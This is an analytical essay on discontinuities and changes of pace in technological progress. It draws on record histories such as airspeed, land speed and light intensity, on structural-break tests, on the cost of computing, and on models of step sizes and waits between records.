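After a jump, progress can return to its old pace or continue at a new one. It took more than forty years for another ship to exceed the Great Eastern's internal volume, which looks like a one-time jump. The airspeed record, however, kept rising quickly for nine years after the Fairey Delta 2, which looks like the start of a change in the rate of progress. The records available just after a jump often aren't enough to show which kind it is.

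Suppose two measures have both risen by 1 unit a year for a century and now stand at 100. The first gains an extra 30 units next year, then goes back to gaining 1 unit a year. The second gains 4 units every year from now on.

| Year | Level jump | Rate change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 131 | 104 |
| 10 | 140 | 140 |
| 20 | 150 | 180 |
| 40 | 170 | 260 |

If a record survives for every year, the first measure shows a discontinuity of 30 years. The second ends up far ahead but never reaches the ten-year minimum, because each year brings only about three years of unexpected progress. If no records survive between years 0 and 10, both measures show a gain of 40 units in ten years, which counts as a 30-year discontinuity, and only a later record can show that one of them has sped up.

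More generally, if a measure speeds up just after one record, its next record will show a discontinuity of

*size in years = (new pace / old pace − 1) × years between the records*

The rate of progress has to increase elevenfold to produce a moderate discontinuity when records are a year apart, but it only has to double when they are ten years apart. For exponential trends, this rate is the logarithmic growth rate.

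Book production in Western Europe shows how much this can matter. AI Impacts used one figure every 50 or 100 years, and found that the doubling time fell from 104 to 43 years shortly after the invention of the printing press. Even if growth sped up without a sudden jump, the formula would give a discontinuity of about 70 years with figures 50 years apart, and about 140 years with figures 100 years apart.

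### The link between jumps and faster progress

Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If the connection is real, a discontinuity is a sign that more fast progress may follow. She called this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it, and warned that the numbers might be slightly off because the researchers had not measured them carefully.

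Chance alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. Twenty of the 38 trends had a discontinuity of ten years or more, so if discontinuities were unrelated to rate changes, about 8 of the 15 trends should have had one. The probability of 14 or more having one would be around 1 in 20,000. Several of the trends overlap, so this figure somewhat overstates the evidence, but the pattern would still be surprising if it were due to chance.

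The measuring rules are a better explanation for at least part of it. AI Impacts compares the first points after a speed-up with the old pace, so a large enough speed-up automatically counts as a discontinuity. A one-time jump can also be mistaken for a lasting speed-up. The first imaginary measure gained an average of 4 units a year between years 0 and 10, although its ordinary pace never changed. On a graph with few points, such a jump can look like the start of a steeper line, and Grace identified the rate changes at a glance.

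Her finding also starts from the rate changes, whereas a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps lead to faster progress. Fourteen of the 20 trends with discontinuities had a rate change that coincided with one, but those 20 trends contain 88 discontinuities. If only one discontinuity in each of the 14 trends coincided with a rate change, the share would be 14 in 88, or 16%. The true share could be higher, since some trends had more than one rate change.

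### How long the faster periods lasted

One way to check whether a jump changed the rate of progress is to leave out the jump and measure the pace after it. By this check, progress in high-temperature superconductors was faster after the jump, but only for about six years. The length of the faster period can vary, as three other measures show.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Faster pace | Length of faster period | Afterwards |
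|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 13 months, 1964–65 | About 5 mph a year until 1997, then no new record |
| Airspeed | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year, or 103 without the 1956 jump | 9 years, 1956–65 | 11 mph a year until 1976, then no new official record |
| Light intensity | About 0.5% a year | About 90% a year | At least 65 years, 1943–2008 | Data end in 2008 |

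The airspeed record jumped with the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956, and afterward it rose faster than it had before. AI Impacts puts the faster pace at 129 miles per hour a year, but that figure includes the jump because AI Impacts calculated it from the record before the Fairey Delta 2. From the Fairey Delta 2's 1,132 miles per hour to the 2,070 reached by a Lockheed YF-12A in 1965, the record rose by about 103 miles per hour a year. That is more than six times the old pace, and about twice the pace of the fastest earlier stretch of about two years, from July 1953 to August 1955, when the record rose by about 50 miles per hour a year.

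The faster progress did not last. Over the very long run, a short period of fast progress has much the same effect as a one-time jump. If the airspeed record had kept rising by 16 miles per hour a year after 1955, it would reach the actual 1976 record of 2,193 miles per hour in about 2041.

The date of the change also depends on which aircraft are included. AI Impacts included only official records, but the Bell X-1, an American rocket plane, reached 891 miles per hour in 1947. The official record was still 822 in 1955.

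Progress in the land speed record sped up far more, but for a much shorter time. According to Michigan Public (2024), the record had stood for 16 years when Craig Breedlove drove a jet car at over 407 miles per hour in 1963. He beat the old record by only about 13 miles per hour, so the first jet car was not a discontinuity. In October 1964, Breedlove and two rival teams raised the record from 413 to 537 miles per hour in under four weeks, and by November 1965 it was about 600.

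AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no ten-year jump relative to a single trend, partly because the burst followed such a long stall. From 1898 to 1947, the record rose by an average of 7.3 miles per hour a year. At that pace, it would have reached about 527 miles per hour by November 1965. Roughly two thirds of the gain since 1947 therefore only returned the record to its earlier trend. Even if the whole burst is treated as one step, it put the record only about ten years ahead of that trend.

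When the researchers divide the history of the land speed record into shorter trends, they find four discontinuities. Two came in October 1964, and the British car ThrustSSC produced the other two in September and October 1997. Nobody has broken ThrustSSC's record since, so the 1997 jumps did not begin a period of faster progress.

A jet aircraft had flown at 606 miles per hour in 1945, but until December 1964 the international body for motor sport accepted land speed records only from cars whose engines drove their wheels. This rule may have discouraged people from building jet cars earlier. If so, the sudden change of pace partly reflects which cars were eligible for the record.

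### Argon flashes and lasers

Light intensity, the power that light delivers to a given area, had both a one-time jump and a change in its rate of progress, with separate causes. The jump came in 1943, when Manhattan Project scientists needed very bright flashes to photograph explosions. They surrounded a high explosive with argon, and the shock heated the gas to about 25,000 K, around five times the temperature of earlier sources. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* estimates that this was about 1,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace does not count the jump as robust. Sources that shine because they are hot have hardly improved since.

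Lasers, which first worked in 1960, brought the lasting change. Earlier lights mostly became more intense by getting hotter. A laser can become far more intense without becoming equally hot, because it amplifies light in an orderly way and can concentrate it into very short pulses on a tiny spot. Maximum intensity doubled about every four months for the first fifteen years, and about once a year on average over roughly five decades. The most intense lasers eventually reached 10¹⁶ times the intensity of an argon flash.

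A single growth rate from 1943 combines these two developments, and published rates differ. AI Impacts' case study gives about 190% a year, while Grace gives 90%. A 10¹⁶-fold gain over 65 years is growth of 76% a year, whereas 190% a year would have produced a gain of about 10³⁰. The higher figure may come from writing a yearly multiplication by 1.9 as 190% growth, when it is 90% growth.

Lasers did not count as a discontinuity of even ten years, largely because AI Impacts compared them with a steep trend. After the argon flash of 1943, AI Impacts started a new trend from the mercury arc lamp of 1936. The size of the 1943 jump implies that the argon flash was roughly 50 times as intense as that lamp, so a trend through the two points grows by nearly 80% a year. The first laser came 17 years after the argon flash and had to be on the order of 10,000 times as intense just to match this trend,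 and millions of times as intense to be ten years ahead. Against the slow trend before 1936, lasers would have been an enormous jump.

### Testing for a change of slope

AI Impacts judged changes of pace by eye, but economists have formal tests for them. If a researcher already suspects a particular date, the Chow test compares one straight line through all the data with separate lines before and after that date. Let *S₁* be the sum of the squared errors around the single line, *S₂* the sum around the two lines, and *n* the number of data points. Then

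*F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]*

Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one. A large F-statistic means they fit better than the extra parameters alone would explain. Comparing fits in which only the level changes, only the slope changes, or both change can help distinguish a one-time jump from a change in the rate of progress.

Usually nobody knows the date in advance. In 1960, Quandt proposed calculating the statistic for every permitted date and keeping the largest value, as *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) describes. That value has to pass a higher threshold, because the largest of many values will often be high by chance. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

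A researcher must also leave enough data on each side of a possible break. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) sets a minimum length for each segment as a fraction of the whole series. With 20 data points and a minimum of 15%, the test cannot detect a change that affects only the last two points, even though forecasters most want to know about recent changes. The same minimum would rule out treating the land speed burst as a separate segment, because it lasted about 1% of the record's history and produced eight of its nearly 60 records.

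A model of land speed also needs at least two breaks, one where the burst begins and one where it ends. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends testing first for any break, then for a second, and so on. It suggests a 1% threshold for each test to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less with up to five breaks.

Short series are a problem even when the date of a possible change is known, because random shocks can look like a change of pace. In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model of technology costs, a few lucky years in a row look just like a faster trend. A random walk is an example of a unit-root process, in which shocks have permanent effects. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests that distinguish unit roots from broken trends as one of the field's three main advances of the previous fifteen years.

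Their data also give a rough idea of how many years of evidence it takes to detect a change of pace. A typical yearly shock was about as large as the yearly improvement itself. If the pace of such a technology doubles and there are *n* years of data on each side of the change, the typical error in the measured change is √(2/*n*) times the old pace. With five years on each side, the change is only 1.6 times this error, less than the usual standard of about 2. With twenty years, it is 3.2 times the error. Detection is harder still if the date of the change is unknown. A sixfold change like the one in airspeed would be much easier to detect.

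Some tests can miss even a very large break. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* cites simulations in which one version of a common test became less likely to detect a change in the average as the change grew, and the chance of detection could fall to zero. This version estimates the normal amount of noise by assuming that no break occurred, so a huge break makes the data look very noisy.

These tests also assume that the pace changes on a particular date, but Grace left open whether the changes she saw were abrupt or gradual. The pace of growth in record bridge spans may have changed gradually. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in technological progress* finds no clear turning point, but a test for a single break would still give a best-fitting date.

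## The smooth record of computing and communications

Over about a century, engineers changed the basic device in computers from gears to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. If a new kind of device usually caused a jump, the history of computing should contain several. AI Impacts did not include the cost of computing in its case studies, so nobody selected this record for looking likely to jump. Researchers may instead have been drawn to it because it was known for steady progress.

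### The cost of computing since 1850

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compares 253 devices with arithmetic done by hand. Its unit of computing power is a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. By 2006, machines were about 2 trillion times as fast as that person, and the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation had fallen by a factor of about 7 trillion. Most of this progress came after 1945.

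| Period | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% |
| From 1995 | 60.8% |

A Chow test gave 1944 as the most likely date of the break, though the data could not clearly separate it from neighboring years. The table shows a change in rate, though Nordhaus calls the break a discontinuity. He fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of cost, so his model could represent changes in slope but not sudden jumps.

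His figures for the typical machine of each period give a rough check for a step. From hand calculation to the machines of 1900–39, speed rose by about 4.0% a year and cost fell by about 2.2% a year. The typical machine of the 1940s came about 24 years later, was 94 times as fast and calculated at 28% of the cost. By AI Impacts' formula, that is

*speed: ln(94) / 0.040 − 24 ≈ 90 years*

*cost: ln(1 / 0.28) / 0.022 − 24 ≈ 34 years*

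These apparent jumps may just be rapid growth between two widely spaced data points. Estimates for early machines also differ by up to a factor of three. But electronics clearly put speed much further ahead of its trend than it put cost, because the first electronic computers were very expensive.

After 1945 the trend rose 45% a year, so an advance had to reach 90 times the level the trend predicted to count as a ten-year discontinuity.

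In *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), Coyle and Hampton took new types of chip and cloud computing into account. They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

Nordhaus had to join several performance tests end to end, because no single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer. Small errors at each join could have added up. To check, he had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test, it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, close to the 410 billion in his index.

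### Storing, moving and processing information

Other measures of information technology, like computing speed, improved quickly for more than a century. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) summarize their earlier results for three functions, regardless of which device performed them. Bandwidth here means the amount of data a link carries per second.

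| Function | Measure | Period | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Information per unit of volume | 1880–2004 | 21% |
| Storage | Information per dollar | 1920–2004 | 26% |
| Transport | Bandwidth | 1850–2004 | 19% |
| Transport | Bandwidth, adjusted for cable length and cost | 1850–2004 | 19% |
| Processing | Calculations per second | 1890–2004 | 37% |
| Processing | Calculations per second per dollar | 1890–2004 | 31% |

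Koh and Magee found no discontinuities in these measures when one technology displaced another. They also found none in energy technologies, which were a harder test because they improved by only 3% to 13% a year.

The energy result has two weak points, however. Koh and Magee left out explosives and nuclear reactions, which excluded the largest known jump in the field. They also lacked data from the years when electricity began to replace belts, shafts and ropes for carrying power over a distance. In 1890 electric lines were perhaps 100 times as capable as these mechanical systems, measured by power multiplied by distance, and Koh and Magee allow that there may have been "a modest capability discontinuity". But mechanical transmission was improving by only about 0.7% a year, so a hundredfold gain equals roughly 660 years of progress at that rate.

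Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether the six information series were really exponential. They fitted a more flexible curve:

*performance = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)*

Here *t* is time, and α and β set the level and pace. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, each doubling takes less time than the last, as on the hyperbola that fits British warships. Nagy and colleagues found a negative λ and rejected exponential growth in all six series.

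Two exponential trends joined at a break fit the data about as well as a single, gradually accelerating curve, so the data don't show whether computing changed pace in the 1940s or had been speeding up all along. If progress is accelerating, an exponential forecast will be too low, and ordinary advances will look ahead of trend and may be miscounted as jumps.

### Optical fiber and earlier cables

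Optical fiber shows how much the assumed curve can matter. It carries data as light, whereas earlier cables carried electrical signals. Someone suggested it to AI Impacts as a possible jump in bandwidth multiplied by distance, a common measure because engineers often have to give up some of one to gain more of the other.

Fiber was 27 years ahead of an exponential trend, and two or three later advances may also count as substantial discontinuities on that trend. But the growth rate rose between 1840 and 2015, and the data fit a double exponential well, which is a curve on which the logarithm of performance grows exponentially. No advance was at least ten years ahead of that curve, and AI Impacts preferred this interpretation.

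The 27-year figure also depends on a chart that shows only the main types of system and omits small improvements. The most advanced copper system of 1975 carried 274 megabits a second, but its signal needed boosting about every kilometer. The first commercial fiber system carried only 45 megabits a second, but with up to ten kilometers between boosters. Multiplying speed by the distance between boosters gives 274 for copper and 450 for fiber, an improvement of 64%. At the rate of improvement around that time, 11% a year, this is about five years of progress.

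AI Impacts found no ten-year jump within optical fiber from 1975 to 2000 either. Fiber replaced copper under the Atlantic in the 1980s without causing such a jump in total capacity. That capacity grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001 and then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts suspects that telecommunications companies overinvested during the dot-com boom. This case study has known errors, but its results are still good evidence of smooth progress, because AI Impacts was looking for trends that might have jumped.

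### Why new devices left the trend smooth

A new device often starts out worse than the old one in some important respect, as fiber did. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) describes the progress of a single technology as an S-shaped curve with a slow start. If the new device then improves faster than the old one, it can overtake it without a jump, unless it faces a threshold, as aircraft did over the Atlantic.

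Batteries and capacitors, which both store electrical energy, could follow this pattern. In Koh and Magee's data, the energy capacitors hold per liter grew by 21.5% a year, compared with 3.7% for batteries, but capacitors still held only about a hundredth as much. At those rates they would need 29 years to catch up, and would then start setting records by small margins.

Old devices can also remain competitive for a long time. In Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion competed against the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan. The champion averaged 75 seconds for each set of additions, compared with 120 for the operator, and won four of the five contests. Few people could use an abacus that well, though. Nordhaus estimates that abacus users with the lowest Japanese license were only about 10% faster than people working by hand.

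Electronic computers only partly fit this explanation. They were far faster than mechanical calculators almost from the beginning, but their cost held them back. Something similar may have happened in the 1980s, when the typical machine in Nordhaus's data had half the memory of its 1970s counterpart, but each calculation cost about a twelfth as much. A shift toward personal computers would explain this.

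Another reason for smooth progress is that a computer's performance depends on many parts. One of the formulas that Nordhaus used, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, shows the effect:

*power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]*

Word length is the number of binary digits a machine handles at once. With 32-digit words and a memory of 1,024 units, the top line of the formula equals 32. Making the memory 1,000 times larger raises it only to about 42, an increase of 31%. Some of this smoothing comes from the formula itself, which counts only the logarithm of memory. But real performance did draw on several sources of improvement. From 1982 to 2001, it grew 18% a year faster than transistor density would have implied.

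Measuring performance per dollar also removes jumps like the Great Eastern's. A rich customer can get a very fast computer by paying for more processors (IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had 131,072 in 2006), but this doesn't make each calculation cheaper. One IBM supercomputer sold in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer of 2004.

Many people attribute the steady progress in computing to a shared schedule. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular pace. The industry later planned its research around this forecast, known as Moore's law. If each company expects its suppliers and rivals to keep to the schedule, it has reason to spend whatever is needed to keep up, but little reason to go much faster.

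Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, argues that Moore's forecast did not create the trend, because computing had already improved about ten-million-fold before he made it. Magee also counted more than 40 long exponential trends, with rates from about 1% to 45% a year, and says that nobody had predicted any of the others. Nordhaus's rates also support this argument, because the slowest postwar decade for improvement began in 1975, ten years after the forecast.

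This evidence shows that progress can be exponential without a schedule, but the schedule may still have affected how steady progress was after 1965. Testing that would require comparing the scatter around the trend before and after companies began to coordinate.

Koh and Magee prefer to explain exponential growth by the accumulation of knowledge. If engineers build on everything earlier engineers learned, each improvement may be roughly proportional to the level already reached. They add that the rate of progress might change abruptly if a new approach relied on a different body of knowledge. This idea fits the 1940s reasonably well, when electronics replaced mechanical engineering as the basis of computing.

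### Improvement rates across technologies

Computing and communications are among the fastest-improving technologies with long records, but most technologies have no such records. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to estimate improvement rates from patents instead. They sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 groups, each covering one function and one body of knowledge, and measured how central each group's patents were in the patent citation network. Earlier work on about 30 technologies with known rates had shown that centrality predicts how fast a technology improves.

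The estimated rates of progress range from 1.9% a year for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for software that manages applications on computer networks. Most of the fastest groups are software. Even if these are ordinary compound rates, an advance worth ten years of progress would be a gain of about 21% in the slowest group and nearly 150,000-fold in the fastest.

The estimates for software are also the hardest to check, because researchers have rarely measured its performance over long periods. The method cannot detect jumps, because it gives each group a single average rate. A technology that improved in a few large steps could have the same average as one that improved a little every month.

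### Why algorithms can jump

The price of computing leaves out most of the progress in software. Nordhaus timed machines on set tasks and did not count the cost or productivity of the programs people run on them. A better algorithm, or step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, can suddenly let the same machine solve that problem thousands of times faster.

The gain can depend on the size of the problem, as it does in sorting a list. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and moves it back to its place among those already sorted. For a list of *n* items in random order, this takes about *n*²/4 comparisons. Merge sort puts small groups in order and repeatedly combines them, which takes about *n* log₂ *n* comparisons. The last column below converts the gain into years of computing progress at Nordhaus's postwar average of 45% a year.

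| Items in the list | Insertion sort, comparisons | Merge sort, comparisons | Gain | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 33 | None | 0 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 | 25-fold | 7 |
| 1 million | 250 billion | 20 million | 12,500-fold | 21 |
| 1 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 30 billion | 8 million-fold | 35 |

The same idea is therefore useless for ten items, falls short of a moderate discontinuity for a thousand, and easily qualifies as one for a million. Someone who tested it on short lists would have seen little benefit. The gain also grows after the invention, because faster computers let people work on larger problems.

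Merge sort, however, appeared before there was a long trend of slower sorting programs for it to interrupt. John von Neumann wrote it down in 1945, the same year that Konrad Zuse wrote down an insertion sort, when there were hardly any computers to run either. If people find a fairly good algorithm soon after they start work on a problem, the largest improvement may come before there is a trend to compare it with.

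Later gains can also be smaller in practice than in theory. Computer scientists often compare algorithms by the number of steps they need in the worst case, but an old method with a terrible worst case may work well on the problems people actually have. A small gain in theory can also make a large practical difference when users need a certain level of accuracy. Suppose a user needs answers within 10% of the best possible. If the old approximate method guaranteed answers within 13% and a new one guarantees 8%, the user may be able to replace an extremely slow exact calculation with a fast approximate one.

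## How the sizes of steps in technological progress are distributed

A count of discontinuities uses only the largest steps, though ordinary steps are far more numerous. If the sizes of all steps followed a known pattern, the ordinary ones would help us estimate how often large ones occur. For example, earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude, so the small earthquakes in a region indicate how often to expect big ones. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) suggests that a similar law may hold for the impact of ideas.

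How much can be inferred from the small steps depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly steps become rarer as they get larger. A normal distribution (the bell curve) has a very thin tail. About one value in 740 is more than 3 standard deviations above average, and about one in a billion is more than 6 standard deviations above. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) defines a heavy-tailed distribution as one in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A common example is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). Steps ten times as large are ten times rarer if α is 1 and a thousand times rarer if α is 3.

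### Yearly changes in cost

In Farmer and Lafond's random walk model, each yearly change in a technology's log cost is a steady drift plus a random shock. The shocks follow a normal distribution, and their standard deviation is the technology's volatility. Solar modules had a drift of −0.10 (negative because costs were falling) and a volatility of 0.15, so a year in which their cost rose by 5% would be only about one standard deviation from the average.

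In the simplest version of the model, each shock is independent of the last. Real costs showed positive autocorrelation, meaning that unusually good years tended to follow good ones and bad years bad ones. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over:

*change in log cost = drift + new shock + 0.63 × last year's shock*

Some of this carryover may come from averaging costs over each year. If a price drops in the middle of a year and stays down, the yearly average falls by about half the drop in that year and by the rest in the next.

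To test the model, Farmer and Lafond forecast later costs from each past date, estimating the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for the 53 technologies that had clearly improved. The errors grew with time about as the model predicted, and a single curve described the volatility-adjusted errors for all the technologies. Without the carryover, the predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the actual ones. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

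The data contain several clear breaks in trend, which the model leaves out. The forecast errors include the effects of these breaks, so Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large and common enough to make forecasting fail. But they chose the value 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the actual ones. Averaging estimates from the individual cost histories gave only about 0.25, which their tests rejected. The higher value may therefore compensate for something missing from the model, possibly the breaks.

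### How unusual a ten-year jump would be

For a technology to gain ten extra years of progress in a single year, it needs a shock ten times as large as its drift. Ignoring minus signs, the number of standard deviations is

*10 × drift / volatility*

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, list more precise values for 51 of the 53 technologies.

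| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Ten-year jump, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aluminum | −0.022 | 0.080 | 2.8 |
| Solar modules | −0.121 | 0.153 | 7.9 |
| Milk | −0.020 | 0.023 | 8.7 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.446 | 0.383 | 11.6 |
| Transistors | −0.498 | 0.240 | 20.8 |

The median for the 51 technologies is about 10. Only three series, two for aluminum and one for magnesium, are below 5.

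The chance of such a shock depends almost entirely on how heavy the distribution's tail is. Farmer and Lafond also simulated shocks from two Student distributions, which resemble the normal distribution but have heavier tails, especially the one with 3 degrees of freedom. The table gives the chance of a favorable shock of each size in any one year, with all three distributions scaled to the same standard deviation.

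| Size of shock | Normal | Student, 7 degrees of freedom | Student, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 620 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 20 standard deviations | 1 in 4 × 10⁸⁸ | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 38,000 |

If shocks were normally distributed, a typical technology would never make ten years of progress in one year. With the heaviest-tailed distribution, it would do so about once every 4,800 years, so a group of 50 technologies would produce one such jump about once a century.

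Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails. In their simulations, heavy tails increased errors mostly in forecasts a few years ahead, but the actual errors were larger than the simplest model predicted at long horizons too. This is a weak test for very large shocks. Heavy tails would matter most one and two years ahead, and there the actual errors were a little larger than even the model with carryover predicted, though within the margin of error. They also estimated each volatility from only five changes. With so few, a forecast one year ahead will miss by ten estimated standard deviations in a given direction about once in 2,500 tries, even if the shocks are normally distributed.

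The published figures also allow a rough check for jumps in the cost histories, because a jump raises the measured volatility. If a cost falls at a steady rate for 15 years, except for one year with a ten-year jump, its volatility will be about 1.5 times its drift. Allowing for the length of each series, about 40 of the 51 technologies have too little volatility to contain such a jump, and none has enough to contain a 100-year jump. This check assumes that the pace was otherwise similar throughout, so it could miss a jump between a slow period and a fast one.

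The absence of 100-year jumps is limited evidence about how often they happen. The 51 series contain about 900 yearly changes, so if such jumps occurred at AI Impacts' average rate of 0.1% a year, there would still be about a 40% chance of seeing none. The significance test that cut Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies to 53 also tends to remove series with huge jumps. In the 15-year example, a 100-year jump would add so much volatility that the technology would fail the test.

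### Waits between records

A record can stand for a long time even if nothing about the search for a better one has changed. Suppose people make a series of attempts whose quality varies at random, each independent of the others. The tenth attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of being the best so far, because any of the first ten is equally likely to be the best. The *n*th attempt has a chance of 1/*n*, and the expected number of records after many attempts is about

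*ln n + 0.58*

Krug and Jain explain in *Breaking records in the evolutionary race* that if attempts are independent draws from the same continuous distribution of quality, the *n*th has a 1/*n* chance of setting a record, whatever the distribution. A thousand attempts therefore produce about 7.5 records on average, and a million produce about 14.4. After *n* attempts, the chance that the record survives another *w* is *n*/(*n* + *w*), so after 1,000 attempts there is an even chance that the next record will take at least 1,000 more. The average wait is infinite because a few waits are extremely long. The timing of records in this model is the same whether their sizes have thin tails or heavy ones, so a long plateau is no sign that the next step will be large.

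*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) compared real records with this model. It used 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks from nine datasets, covering superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks, biomedical contests, two data science platforms, programming contests, Formula 1 racing and experiments in which people improved a wheel. Kaggle, one of the data science platforms, supplied 85% of the solutions, but three patterns appeared in all nine datasets.

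First, the waits between records were heavy-tailed, with most attempts falling within a few long periods when nobody beat the record. Second, records became rarer as attempts accumulated, but more slowly than in the model of independent attempts. Third, recent records made another one soon more likely, and the longer a record had stood, the longer the remaining wait was likely to be. Small early differences between tasks therefore grew, and the long-run number of records varied much more than it would have if each record had been independent of the last.

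Yin and Wang explain all three patterns with a model in which every solution has many parts. In a radical attempt, an inventor replaces all the parts with random new versions. In an incremental attempt, the inventor starts from the best existing solution and changes one part. If that fails, the next incremental attempt tries another version of the same part. After a success, the search moves to a new part, which is often easier to improve, so records come in bursts. The number of records after *n* attempts grows roughly in proportion to *n*/ln *n*, so going from a thousand attempts to a million multiplies the number of records by about 500. The factor would be about 2 if attempts were independent, and 1,000 if every attempt had the same chance of success.

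This growth rate doesn't depend on the share of radical attempts, as long as some attempts are incremental. The model is much less informative about the sizes of steps, because Yin and Wang assume that radical attempts vary more in quality than all the accumulated small improvements. So the model isn't evidence that radical ideas cause the biggest jumps.

They did test two of its other predictions. In programming contests, participants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the best solution as when they couldn't. In data science contests that kept solutions secret, the record holder continued to set new records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chance of setting one fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*.

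All these results are in terms of attempts, not years. A wait of 1,000 attempts could last an afternoon in a popular online contest, or nearly 30 years in a field where people make three attempts a month. Growth in effort can also hide that records are becoming harder to set. If the total number of attempts doubles every year, ln *n* rises by about 0.7 a year, so even independent attempts produce records at a steady rate of about 0.7 a year.

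### Steps in commercial products

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, measured the waits between steps in years. They collected 804 technology-years of data on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. For each technology, they tracked the performance of the best product on sale and counted any improvement, however small, as a step. Their Step and Wait model uses a technology's own history and the histories of the other technologies to forecast the size of its next step and the time until it comes.

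Sood and colleagues tested the Step and Wait model on the last five years of each series. Its median error was 0.20, compared with 0.45 for an exponential curve and about 0.3 for three S-shaped curves. But assuming no change gave an error of 0.24, which beat every smooth curve. When they added information such as the number of competing technologies, the model's error fell to 0.13. As a percentage of performance, however, this version's median error was 7%, compared with 6% for assuming no change. Much of the model's advantage over smooth curves therefore came from its assumption that the best product on sale often stays the same for years.

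A large step after a long wait can be exactly on trend, because AI Impacts' formula subtracts the years that have passed. The table illustrates how often a step would be large enough to count. Its last column is based on the assumptions that each step follows an average wait and that step sizes have an exponential distribution, one of the shapes the model allows.

| Technology | Typical step | Average wait, years | Share of steps that would be ten-year discontinuities |
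|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lighting | 1.1-fold | 19.7 | 22% |
| Optical memory | 3.6-fold | 10.8 | 15% |
| Copper and aluminum data cables | 12-fold | 5.2 | 5% |
| Optical fiber | 9-fold | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| Magnetic memory | 1.4-fold | 1.3 | 0.01% |

Incandescent lighting would have the most frequent discontinuities per step, although its steps are the smallest. It improved so slowly that a step only one and a half times the usual size would bring ten extra years of progress. An exponential distribution isn't heavy-tailed, so ten-year discontinuities don't require a heavy tail if records are far apart.

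Sood and colleagues also found that more recent technologies improved in larger steps, with shorter waits between them, and that steps were smaller and waits longer where technologies competed more. Their model assumes that they found every product on sale and that performance did not improve between steps.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the yearly best values of 29 product capabilities. Of 63 episodes of substantial advance, 49 lasted one year. In 73 three-year periods that began with an advance, an average of 79% of the total gain (in logarithms) came in the first year. That percentage is high partly because the periods were chosen to start with a year of progress. The first year's share would tend to be unusually large even if progress in each year were independent of progress in the others.

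### Why yearly costs look smoother than records

Average costs and records for the same technology can show steps of very different sizes. Suppose a new product sells for 50 and the old one for 100. If the new product has 20% of sales in the first year, 50% in the second and all of them in the third, the average price falls from 100 to 90, then 75, then 50. The record for the lowest price falls from 100 to 50 at once.

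Adding up the costs of different parts has a similar effect. If a part that accounts for 20% of the total becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls by only 18%. For example, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) forecasts a roughly exponential fall in the cost of wind turbines but almost no change in the other costs of building a wind farm. Parts can also limit one another's improvement, as *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, 2009) found in a model of complex designs.

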